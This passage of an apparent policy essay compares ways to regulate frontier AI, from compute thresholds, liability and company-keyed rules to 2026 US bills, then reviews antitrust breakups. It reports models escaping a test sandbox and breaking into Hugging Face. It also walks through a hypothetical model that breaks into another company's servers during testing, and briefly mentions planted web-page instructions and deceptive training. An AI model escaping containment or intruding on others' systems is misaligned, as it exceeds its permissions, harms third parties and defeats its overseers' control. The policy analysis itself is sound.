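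Even Hooker's own company did not ask governments to give up on thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers, suggests making them dynamic, defining more clearly how to count FLOP, and adding other ways to decide which models need scrutiny. (Cohere sells AI models, so it has an interest in the outcome.)

### What general law already covers

Much of the conduct that worries legislators is already unlawful or could lead to a lawsuit. Negligence law requires anyone who fails to take reasonable care to pay for the harm that results. In a case about AI, a court would ask what tests a careful developer would have run and what the defendant knew about its model's failures. Product liability makes sellers liable for defective designs and missing warnings, sometimes without proof of carelessness, although American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.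 Public nuisance law lets a state sue over an unreasonable interference with public health or safety, and the court can order the defendant to stop as well as to pay.

The FTC can also act against unfair business practices. Federal law defines these as practices that cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Because a likely injury is enough, the commission can act before anyone is hurt.

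None of these laws mentions FLOP, so none needs amending when training methods change. A court in 2026 can ask whether a developer should have tested its model for autonomous hacking, even if no legislature thought to require such a test. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that courts and regulators might still treat training compute as a proxy for risk under existing law. A developer that had spent $70 million on a training run might struggle to argue that it didn't expect the model to be very capable.

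The main drawback is that most of this law depends on a victim who can prove a case. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital has to show that the developer's carelessness, not only the crime, caused its losses. It also has to find out which model the criminal used.

### When lawsuits work better than safety rules

The standard theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, compares lawsuits after accidents with safety rules before them. The choice depends on four conditions:

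- whether a regulator or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the party could pay in full for the harm
- whether it might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

Differences in knowledge mostly favour liability, because a developer knows its model, test results and customers better than any official does. A regulator who cannot tell safe companies from dangerous ones has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047. But officials sometimes know more than developers. An intelligence agency, for example, may know which foreign governments are trying to steal models. Developers who underestimate that danger will spend too little on security, however much they fear lawsuits.

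Liability is also generally cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to check everyone. The saving is small for frontier models, because so few companies develop them, but much larger for the many businesses that build products on those models.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens the case for liability. Shavell had in mind harms that are hard to trace, such as a cancer that might come from a workplace or from medical X-rays, and harms spread so thinly that no single victim would bother to sue. AI can cause both kinds. A fraudulent email does not show which model wrote it, and a million people who each lose $20 are unlikely to sue individually.

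A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how these conditions trade off. In its numerical example, the harm from an accident varies evenly from $10,000 to $100,000 depending on who causes it. Each party knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the overall spread. If the regulator acts alone, the best uniform standard makes everyone spend $86.12 on care. Shavell then compares this standard with liability in three cases:

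| Each party's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method if used alone | Best standard if used with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

Liability does better than the uniform standard in the middle case, even though its incentives are weak. A party that could do $100,000 of harm expects to pay only 65% of $70,000, or $45,500, if an accident happens. The uniform standard does worse because it requires too much of the safest parties and too little of the most dangerous ones.

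Using both a standard and liability is best in the first two cases. The standard can then be lower, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous parties spend more than the standard requires. In the third case, liability is too weak to add anything.

### A developer that cannot pay

The economic argument for early duties is that companies take too little care when they cannot pay for a disaster. Shavell's model shows the size of this shortfall. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and its AI model has probability p of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm is p × $50 billion, but the developer expects to lose at most p × $10 billion, so a precaution that prevents $1 of expected harm saves it only 20 cents. The weakest incentive in Shavell's three cases is 30 cents per dollar of expected harm prevented.

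In Shavell's notation, x is spending on care, h is the harm, y is the developer's assets and q is the chance of a lawsuit. Society wants to minimise

x + p(x) × h

while the developer minimises

x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}.

How far care falls short depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. For illustration, let the probability of disaster be 2% without precautions, and let each $100 million of care remove about 63% of whatever risk remains. With x in millions of dollars, p(x) = 0.02 × e^(−x/100). Society's total cost is lowest when the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

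x = 100 × ln(0.02 × 50,000 / 100) = 100 × ln 10 ≈ 230.

For a developer that is certain to face a lawsuit, 10,000 replaces 50,000, and the answer is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.

| | Spending on care | Probability of disaster | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $230 million | 0.2% | $100 million | $330 million |
| Liability, lawsuit certain | $69 million | 1% | $500 million | $569 million |
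| Liability, 50% chance of a lawsuit | $0 | 2% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

When a lawsuit is certain, liability halves the risk, but the remaining risk is still five times what it should be. If the chance of a lawsuit falls to 50%, the developer spends nothing to reduce the risk. A regulator with only a vague idea of the right amount could do better, because requiring any sum between $69 million and about $565 million would keep the total cost lower than under liability with a certain lawsuit.

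The example probably makes large developers look more careless than they are, because they also worry about losing customers and investors, and their owners may care about safety for its own sake. Some large developers could also pay much more than $10 billion. Inability to pay is a bigger problem with small companies, which is a difficulty for Newsom's argument. If small, specialised models can be as dangerous as large ones, some of the most dangerous developers will have the fewest assets to pay damages with.

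### Precise rules and general standards

Negligence law requires a developer to take reasonable care, and a court decides later what that meant. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats this timing as the essential difference between rules and standards. Lawmakers give a rule, such as a speed limit, its content before people act, while courts give a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, its content afterwards.

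Rules usually cost more to create than standards, because somebody has to study the problem first, but they cost less to use, because people don't have to guess what the law requires and courts don't have to work it out in each case. If a rule costs an extra F to write and saves s each time somebody applies the law, it is worth writing when n × s is larger than F, where n is the number of times. A speed limit easily meets this test because millions of people drive every day. Developers release only a few dozen frontier models a year, each somewhat different from the last, so a detailed rule about them may need rewriting before it has saved much. On cost alone, a general standard of care is therefore the better choice for frontier AI.

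Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires. Courts usually make a standard clearer by deciding cases, but no court has decided a case about an AI catastrophe. A developer that wants to know how much testing is reasonable can only guess, and the first judgment might come after the disaster that the testing should have prevented.

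Critics of compute thresholds tend to confuse a law's timing with its level of detail. A compute threshold catches harmless models and misses dangerous ones largely because it is a single number. Lawmakers could write a more detailed rule in advance, with exceptions and several measures of risk, and a court could apply a crude test afterwards. Hooker's and Newsom's objections are therefore stronger against simple rules than against rules made in advance.

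Schuett and colleagues propose a compromise in which governments would start with broad principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers follow them, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. The proposal assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed instructions. It would keep much of a standard's flexibility, but developers would learn what the standard meant while they could still change their practices.

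### Catastrophes beyond compensation

People who favour liability have offered several replies to the objection that no developer could pay for a catastrophe.

The simplest is compulsory insurance. A developer with $10 billion would not choose to insure itself against a $50 billion loss, because four-fifths of the cover would be for losses it would never have to bear. If the law required full cover and the insurer could see what precautions the developer took, a fair premium would be p(x) × $50 billion. Each precaution would then cut the premium by as much as it cut the expected harm, so the developer would spend the full $230 million on care. But if the insurer could not observe precautions, they would not affect the premium, and the developer would lose even its incentive to spend $69 million. Insurers would need to inspect AI companies much as a regulator would, with few past accidents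 to guide them. They might also be unable to pay for the largest disasters.

Another reply, which the law professor Gabriel Weil advocates, is to award punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. In the example, the developer could not pay $40 billion of the potential harm. If near misses are ten times as common as disasters, and the same precautions prevent both, an extra $4 billion in damages for each near miss would make up the missing incentive, and the developer could afford it. If near misses are only twice as common, the figure rises to $20 billion, which the developer could not pay. The method needs at least four near misses for every disaster, and nobody knows whether near misses with AI will be that common.

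American constitutional law is a further obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful, so a near miss that did $20 million of damage could seldom lead to a $4 billion award unless the law changed. Courts also can't award damages for near misses they never hear about. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its models had escaped a test and broken into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

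The most convincing reply is to penalise unsafe conduct before it does any harm, as the law does with drunk drivers who have not hit anyone. If releasing a model without proper testing raises the probability of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point, the expected harm is $500 million. A developer with $10 billion can pay a fine of that size but could not pay for the disaster. But someone has to estimate the probability. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) compares liability with a tax on expected harm and notes that liability avoids the need for this estimate, because a court only has to measure harm that has already happened. Shavell would therefore use liability as fully as possible and a tax only to make up for lawsuits that victims never bring.

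Penalties for unsafe conduct also depend on somebody noticing that a developer skipped a test. No victim will complain, so the law has to make companies keep records or admit inspectors. Few legislators would want to impose that on every software company. The easiest way to limit which companies are covered is by the size of the model or the developer, which would make a conduct-triggered law much like California's.

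Ball proposes a way to encourage developers to accept such scrutiny voluntarily. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect developers from tort lawsuits (civil claims for damages) over customers' misuse of their models. This protection appeals only to developers that fear being sued, so a company with few assets would have little reason to seek it. Ball does not think policing harmful uses would be enough by itself, and also sees shortcomings in relying on tort liability during the transition to advanced AI.

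Ball's bargain also departs from Shavell's model, in which, as in most American law, meeting a safety standard does not excuse a company from paying for harm. The continuing threat of liability allows the standard to be low. If certification removed part of that threat, certifying bodies would have to set higher standards to get the same amount of care.

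## The case for regulating the company or combining triggers

Some writers reject the choice between rules based on the model and rules triggered by conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to the few companies at the frontier, five to ten in the United States by their count. Others would restructure the AI industry. Most of the leading American proposals of 2026 combine a test of the model with a test of the company, and list incidents that the company must report.

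### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating frontier AI is more like regulating banks than drugs. A regulator can approve drugs one at a time because a drugmaker's later actions seldom make a pill that has already shipped more dangerous. But a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail, so American regulators supervise the bank as well. Similarly, an AI model that has passed its tests can still cause harm if users find a way around its safeguards, or if an attacker hides instructions in a web page that it reads.

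They object to model-keyed rules partly on the same technical grounds as others object to compute thresholds. They also doubt that legislators can settle what counts as training compute. A training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, a model may keep learning after release, or an AI system above the threshold may design a more efficient successor that falls below it. Each case allows several reasonable ways to count, and if states choose different ones, the same model could be covered in one state but not another.

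A trigger based directly on dangerous abilities avoids the counting problem, but it gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities, because the law applies to them only once they find one. The public currently relies on developers to look.

Some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons is combined with a much weaker model that knows about them.

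This last argument supports company-wide duties better than it supports a trigger based on the company, since a law with a compute threshold can also impose company-wide duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and call such a law a sensible intermediate step. Their main objections to a compute trigger are therefore that compute is hard to count and that any threshold quickly goes out of date.

They object to regulating uses because such laws bind too many people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a person's access to jobs or services such as banking. On their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules about use also do little about a model that learned to deceive during training, since its users can seldom detect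 the problem and may be its victims. These are good arguments against laws like HB 1709, which apply from the first day of use. They are much weaker against a conduct-triggered rule, such as a duty to report a break-in, which requires nothing of an employer until a break-in occurs.

Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It counts only work on broadly capable models, so a carmaker's spending on driving software would presumably fall outside it. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, it would pay for renting the chips for about fourteen final training runs of 10^26 FLOP, so a company could cross the compute threshold in the state laws while spending well under $1 billion.

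The paper describes a range of possible duties without endorsing any. The lightest would make developers disclose how they train and test models and guard against insider threats. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

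Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one needs a rule for when a changed model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous behaviour it has found in any of its systems, and report separately on major decisions in between.

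Proponents of regulating the company discuss two objections. The first is that a company could split its spending among several subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and with so few frontier developers an attempt to hide would be obvious. The second, more serious objection is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a law about large companies will miss many dangerous models. Proponents reply that the largest developers would still need special rules, but they admit that they have no very good answer for other developers.

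### The California Report's four types of threshold

Governor Newsom asked for expert advice on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorts the possible thresholds into four types.

| Type | Example for AI | Example from other law | When the figure is known |
|---|---|---|---|
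| Developer | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees need not keep certain records of work injuries | At any time |
| Cost | Training compute | Plants that emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants need a Clean Air Act permit | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After development |
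| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules for platforms with 45 million users | After release |

They start from the principle that the threshold should match the purpose of the law. A law meant to spare start-ups can reasonably use employee numbers or revenue, while a law against the misuse of hacking abilities should use tests of those abilities. They then ask when the figure becomes available, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can check it.

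Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds based on generic traits of the developer, such as its size, usually undesirable. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build a very influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic were small by some ordinary measures, such as number of employees. A size threshold could also cover a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

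Most of this criticism does not apply to Ball and Ramakrishnan, because spending on frontier AI research is not a generic measure of company size. A developer with a thousand employees may spend billions on it, while a supermarket chain with a million employees spends almost nothing. The DeepSeek example is still a problem for them, because a company that trains an influential model on less than $1 billion a year would escape their sample trigger. They would have to reply that this case belongs to the wider problem they leave open.

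The spending test also has a weakness under the California criteria. A developer uses the same chips to train models and serve customers, and its accountants decide how much of the cost counts as research. A cloud company can check a customer's compute more easily than an outsider can check how the developer split those costs. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them, and cite earlier experience with AI rules in New York. An advantage of using annual spending is that a company can't reduce it much by redesigning one model.

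They are also sceptical of compute, and would use it at most as an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler propose. They see more promise in thresholds based on tests of dangerous abilities or on a model's effects after release. But experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know who uses it. The thresholds they prefer are therefore the least ready to be written into law, which helps explain why legislators keep using compute and money.

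### Structural tools for the AI industry

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, would change the structure of the industry. They divide it into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate important parts of chip production, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. Some companies work in several layers, so a start-up may depend on a supplier that also competes with it. Narechania and Sitaraman expect rules made in advance to work better than antitrust lawsuits, and warn that waiting gives the largest companies time to entrench their economic and political power.

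Many of their tools come from the law that governs networks, platforms and utilities:

- Structural separation forbids a company to own businesses in two layers, such as cloud computing and models.
- A nondiscrimination rule lets the company own both but makes it serve competitors on equal terms.
- An interoperability rule makes competing products work with the same systems, so that customers can switch.

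In antitrust terms, the first is structural and the other two regulate conduct.

The economic case for rules of this kind is strongest in a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Suppose training a model costs F and answering each request costs c. One company that answers Q requests spends F + cQ, while two companies that split them spend 2F + cQ, so competition wastes F. Narechania argued in earlier work that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly. A 2026 essay in the *Minnesota Law Review* denies that the AI industry is a natural monopoly.

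The formula is consistent with both views. The second F is less wasteful if customers want different kinds of model, or if competition forces both companies to reduce c. A dozen developers had trained models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, which suggests the market can support several firms, although some may never recover their costs.

If the industry is not a natural monopoly, the case for regulating its prices is weak. The case for separation is still fairly strong by comparison, because a cloud company that sells its own models has a reason to give rival developers worse service even when it competes with two other cloud companies. That competition does make it easier for its customers to leave.

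Separation could help safety because a cloud company with no models of its own would have less reason to overlook a dangerous training run on its computers, and could report more credibly how much compute a developer used. But someone would have to give it the job of monitoring and reporting, since New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 impose duties only on model developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. Interoperability would make withdrawing a dangerous model less disruptive. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, customers that could move their work to another company's model stood to lose less.

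Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest that worries about privacy and bias may partly result from market structure. That is plausible where the customer is the person harmed, because a customer with alternatives can leave. Having alternatives doesn't help the victim of a cyberattack, who never chose the model.

Separation, like splitting a developer in two, would leave the reasons to hurry in place, and fairer access to chips and cloud computing should bring in more competitors. More developers would also be harder to supervise, which matters for Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach because it works best with few companies. A nondiscrimination rule could also require a cloud company to serve a reckless developer. An exception for safety would fix this, but the company could then use it to turn away a competitor.

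### The combined proposals of 2026

A law that uses two tests can cover developers that meet both or developers that meet either. Suppose a compute test and a spending test each miss 20% of dangerous developers and wrongly cover 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. (These figures are invented, and real errors would probably overlap.) Requiring both tests would wrongly cover only 1% of harmless developers but miss 36% of dangerous ones. Requiring either test would miss only 4% of dangerous developers but wrongly cover 19% of harmless ones.

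The main American proposals mostly require both, largely to spare small companies.

| Proposal | Model test | Company test | Incidents to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI (August) | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year | Safety incidents, promptly |
| Anthropic's framework (June) | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Loss of control only if it causes death or injury, within 15 days |
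| FRONTIER Act (July) | More than 10^26 operations | None for basic duties; revenue and spending tests for stricter ones | Any loss of control, within 72 hours |
| OpenAI's request (August) | SB 53's 10^26 operations | SB 53's $500 million in revenue for the stricter duties | Adds break-ins by models still in training or testing |

ARI ties company-wide duties to its two tests. A covered developer would file confidential quarterly reports on how far it has automated its own AI research, much as public companies report to the securities regulator. A standing team of government examiners would inspect its safety practices, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. This is close to the intermediate step Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

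Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), addressed mainly to the federal government, proposes a compute threshold ten times lower. Because that threshold is so low, the framework relies mainly on the money test to keep small developers out. Covered developers would publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator. An agency would review the thresholds every year and might later add one based on capability.

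In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The investor David Sacks objected that its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The objection would apply much less to the June framework, which would exempt a start-up with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending, however much compute it used.

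Safety advocates, by contrast, thought the draft was too weak. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, and that evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim thinks the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though better on company security and on models that escape their test environments. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should do that only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own strongest proposals. After the criticism, its head of federal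 affairs said the company would revise the language on state law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, sorts developers into tiers. Any company that has trained, or started training, a model above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents. A developer is "large" if it also has more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer is "very large" if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. Very large developers must also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. Each tier keeps the obligations of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's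 *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The tiers follow the principle that heavier duties need better evidence of risk, but revenue is poor evidence of risk. A laboratory that spends $5 billion a year on research and sells nothing would escape both upper tiers, even if it had the most dangerous model in the country. Once its model crossed the compute threshold, Anthropic's framework would cover the laboratory through its research spending, and ARI's would cover it through its training costs. The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could not respond if better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train.

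The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add provisions on containing models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI responded to the same incident by asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would apply even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 would still cover only frontier developers, so the change would add a conduct trigger to a law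 whose coverage depends on the model.

The request would also burden OpenAI's competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards took "substantial engineering work", and cites an executive who doubts that smaller rivals could absorb such costs. OpenAI's motives may well be mixed, but its proposed definition is narrow. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of reportable events, because broad definitions in other fields have produced too many useless reports. They also note that other industries report near misses, and a break-in that injures nobody is a near miss.

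### One incident under four kinds of rule

Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year, all of it from AI, and spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and development. It trains its largest model so far with 6 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days. At a steady pace, the run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 15. On day 120, during an internal test, the model breaks into another company's servers and copies confidential files. The developer notices the same day. Nobody is injured, nobody steals the model, and the model does not deceive its developer. The developer plans to release it on day 180.

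| Rule | Duties before the intrusion | Duties after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model-keyed, 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) | Notify the regulator by day 29 at the latest; evaluate and secure the model and mitigate its risks | Report if the intrusion meets the law's definition of a serious incident |
| Model-keyed, 10^26 FLOP | None | None |
| Conduct-triggered, any break-in | None | Report by day 123 under a 72-hour deadline, or day 135 under a 15-day one |
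| Conduct-triggered, injury required | None | None |
| Company-keyed, $1 billion in research spending | Disclose safety practices for all models, from the year in which the company plans to spend that much | Describe the behaviour in the next regular report |
| Combined, Anthropic's June framework | Publish a safety framework and regular risk reports; maintain a security programme; engage an evaluator | No incident report; cover any change in the assessed risk in the next risk report and in the documents published at release |
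| Combined, Anthropic's thresholds with OpenAI's definition of an incident | As in the previous row | Report by day 135 under a 15-day deadline |

The company-keyed row assumes that the law adopts the lighter duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, since their paper leaves the choice open.

None of the four combined proposals would require an incident report here. ARI's plan, the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's amendment all start at 10^26 FLOP, so they would not cover this developer unless it had trained a larger model. Anthropic's framework would cover the developer but not the incident, because nobody was hurt. A legislature would have to combine Anthropic's threshold with OpenAI's definition of an incident to require a report.

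Small changes to the facts would change these answers considerably. If the model had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report by day 123, since a model that breaks into another company's servers during a test is presumably out of control. If the developer had earned $200 million and spent $300 million on research, the company-based rule and both combined rules in the table would no longer apply. The EU's threshold would still cover the model, and the rule that covers any break-in would still require a report.

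That last rule looks best in the table because it works for every developer and needs no threshold. But that result assumes the developer noticed the intrusion. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a reporting system works only if companies are equipped to detect the events they must report. A small developer with poor monitoring might never discover an intrusion.

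## What breakups and divestitures achieved

Enforcers have ordered breakups and divestitures for more than a century, and economists and the agencies themselves have studied the results. Merger divestitures have a fairly good record and breakups a more doubtful one. In both, the authorities usually had to keep monitoring for some time afterwards, although structural remedies, unlike a duty to report break-ins, are supposed to need little oversight or, in the strongest version of the claim, none once they are in place.

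### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his associates founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870, and by 1899 it controlled 82% of American refining capacity. Competitors accused it of demanding special terms from the railways, shutting independent refiners out of its pipelines and cutting prices selectively to drive them out of business. The government sued under the Sherman Act in 1906, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order dissolving the company.

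The parent, Standard Oil of New Jersey, held the shares of the other companies. Under the order, it distributed those shares to its shareholders. This created 38 separate companies that at first had the same owners. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, points out that the boundaries between the new companies followed Standard's old internal ones. Ten of the companies were refiners, but they were too far apart to compete much at first. Some had pipelines and a sales network, while others, such as Standard of Kansas, had neither.

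Standard was already losing market share when the court broke it up. Oil had been discovered in Texas, Oklahoma and California, outside its territory, and its share of refining had fallen to 64% by 1911. By 1920 the former Standard companies together had 50%. Crandall calculates that their share shrank by 2.0% a year before the breakup and 2.7% a year after it. At the earlier rate it would have been about 53% in 1920, only about three percentage points higher. But the combined share is a weaker measure of market power after the breakup, because the independent companies could in time compete with one another.

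Crandall also looked for an effect of the 1911 breakup on the output and price of crude oil, using data from 1889 to 1917 and controlling for national income, electricity production and the new oilfields. Neither output nor price showed a statistically significant change after 1911. The test is weak because it covers only six years after the breakup, about half of them during the First World War. It also leaves out gasoline and kerosene, because annual prices for the whole period do not exist.

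Investors did not expect the breakup to have much effect either. In the month the government sued, Standard Oil's shares did 10.9% worse than expected from the market's overall movement, but they recovered about half of this loss within five months. After the Supreme Court's decision, they lost only about 4% by the same measure.

The Standard Oil decree barred any one company from controlling the others again but did not regulate access to pipelines, one of the original complaints. Congress had already addressed that in 1906 by making interstate oil pipelines common carriers, which have to serve competitors. The breakup therefore needed almost no ongoing supervision, but it is hard to show that it achieved much.

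### AT&T

Before 1984, AT&T owned most local telephone companies in the United States, the main long-distance network, and Western Electric, which made AT&T's equipment. In 1974, a small company called MCI began selling ordinary long-distance calls. MCI needed AT&T's local companies to connect those calls, but AT&T often refused or delayed connections to its competitors. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated long-distance service, had first tried to keep MCI out of the market. After losing in court, the FCC tried to regulate the connections, without much success.

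The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974. The case went almost nowhere until Judge Harold Greene took it over in 1978 and brought it to trial in 1981. The parties settled in 1982, and at the start of 1984 AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven regional ones. It kept long distance and manufacturing. The consent decree also told the regional companies how to behave:

- They could not carry calls beyond local areas drawn up under the decree.
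- They could not manufacture telephone equipment.
- They could not sell information services without the court's approval.
- They had to modify their switches to give every long-distance company equal access.

Competition in long distance grew quickly, as the revenue figures in Crandall show.

| Share of long-distance carriers' revenue | 1984 | 1989 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 90.1% | 67.5% | 44.5% |
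| MCI | 4.5% | 12.1% | 19.4% |
| Sprint | 2.7% | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Others | 2.6% | 12.0% | 26.5% |

The breakup needed continuing supervision, and for twelve years Greene's court was in effect a third telephone regulator, alongside the FCC and the states. It had to settle disputes over who owned the wiring inside a customer's home, who could publish the Yellow Pages, and whether writing software counted as manufacturing. The internet then blurred the line between local and long-distance service, because a customer's connection might use a server across the street or across the country. In the first eight years, the regional companies filed 35 to 40 exemption requests a year, or roughly 300 in all. By 1993 the average pending request had been waiting about four years.

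Congress ended the decree in 1996 but replaced the ban on long-distance service with conditions that the regional companies had to meet state by state. Nearly five years later, regulators had allowed only two of them to offer it, one in New York and one in Texas.

Crandall accepts that competition increased after the AT&T breakup but calls the breakup overkill, arguing that equal access alone would have been enough. The evidence comes from Canada and Britain. Canada opened long distance to competition in late 1992 and required equal access, but did not break up Bell Canada. By 1998, new entrants had 36% of the market. Britain required neither a breakup nor equal access, and British Telecom still had about 73% of its market in 1998, some fourteen years after the first competitor entered.

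The comparison with Britain is good evidence for equal access, but the one with Canada is weaker evidence against the breakup than Crandall suggests. Crandall counts the American years from MCI's entry in 1974, so the United States appears to have taken sixteen years to reach a point that Canada reached in under seven. But American competitors had no general right to equal access until the decree. Between 1984 and 1990 their share rose from 10% to 35%, only a little more slowly than in Canada.

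The breakup also made equal access easier to enforce. If AT&T had stayed whole, the FCC would have had to make its local companies treat competitors fairly while AT&T profited from treating them unfairly, and the FCC had already failed at a similar task. After the breakup, the local companies had no long-distance business to favour. Canada's regulator managed without a breakup, but the FCC of the 1970s might not have been able to.

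### Crandall's verdict on monopoly cases

Crandall collected 423 monopoly cases that the government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Of the 336 civil cases, 28% ended in a structural remedy, which Crandall defines broadly to include orders that only kept a firm out of certain lines of business. There were 63 actual divestitures or dissolutions. In 43 of them, the defendants had coordinated their prices, and the court often had only to dissolve a trade association. Another 17 undid mergers. Only three broke up a single company that had not gained its power through mergers or conspired with others.

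Crandall then studied nine leading cases in detail and found that only the AT&T breakup had clearly increased competition. Courts replaced one dominant firm with three in tobacco and aluminium, with no measurable effect on prices. After the Paramount decision of 1948 forced film companies to sell their cinemas, ticket prices may even have risen. A 1956 settlement made IBM open up the market for punched-card machines just as computers were replacing them. (Crandall was a consultant to Microsoft, which was fighting a breakup order at the time.)

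Crandall admits that the data for the older cases are thin, so failing to find an effect in those cases is weak evidence that there was none. Crandall also judges the remedies mainly by prices and output, whereas the Justice Department also aims for a monopoly remedy to reopen the opportunity to compete. A breakup could achieve this some years before prices changed. A before-and-after study of one industry also cannot detect whether companies elsewhere behaved better for fear of the same treatment, a benefit that Crandall concedes is possible.

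Other critics of the same record blame the courts for acting slowly and timidly. If the Standard Oil decree came too late and left every company with the same owners, the lesson may be to act sooner and more boldly. This argument fits Standard Oil and IBM well. It is less convincing for American Tobacco, which still made 86% of the country's cigarettes the year before the court ordered its dissolution. However, one could also call its division into three large firms timid.

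Courts have practical reasons to be cautious about breakups. In 1953, a judge refused to divide United Shoe Machinery, which had only one factory, and in 2025 another judge refused to break up Google's search business.

### How often merger divestitures work

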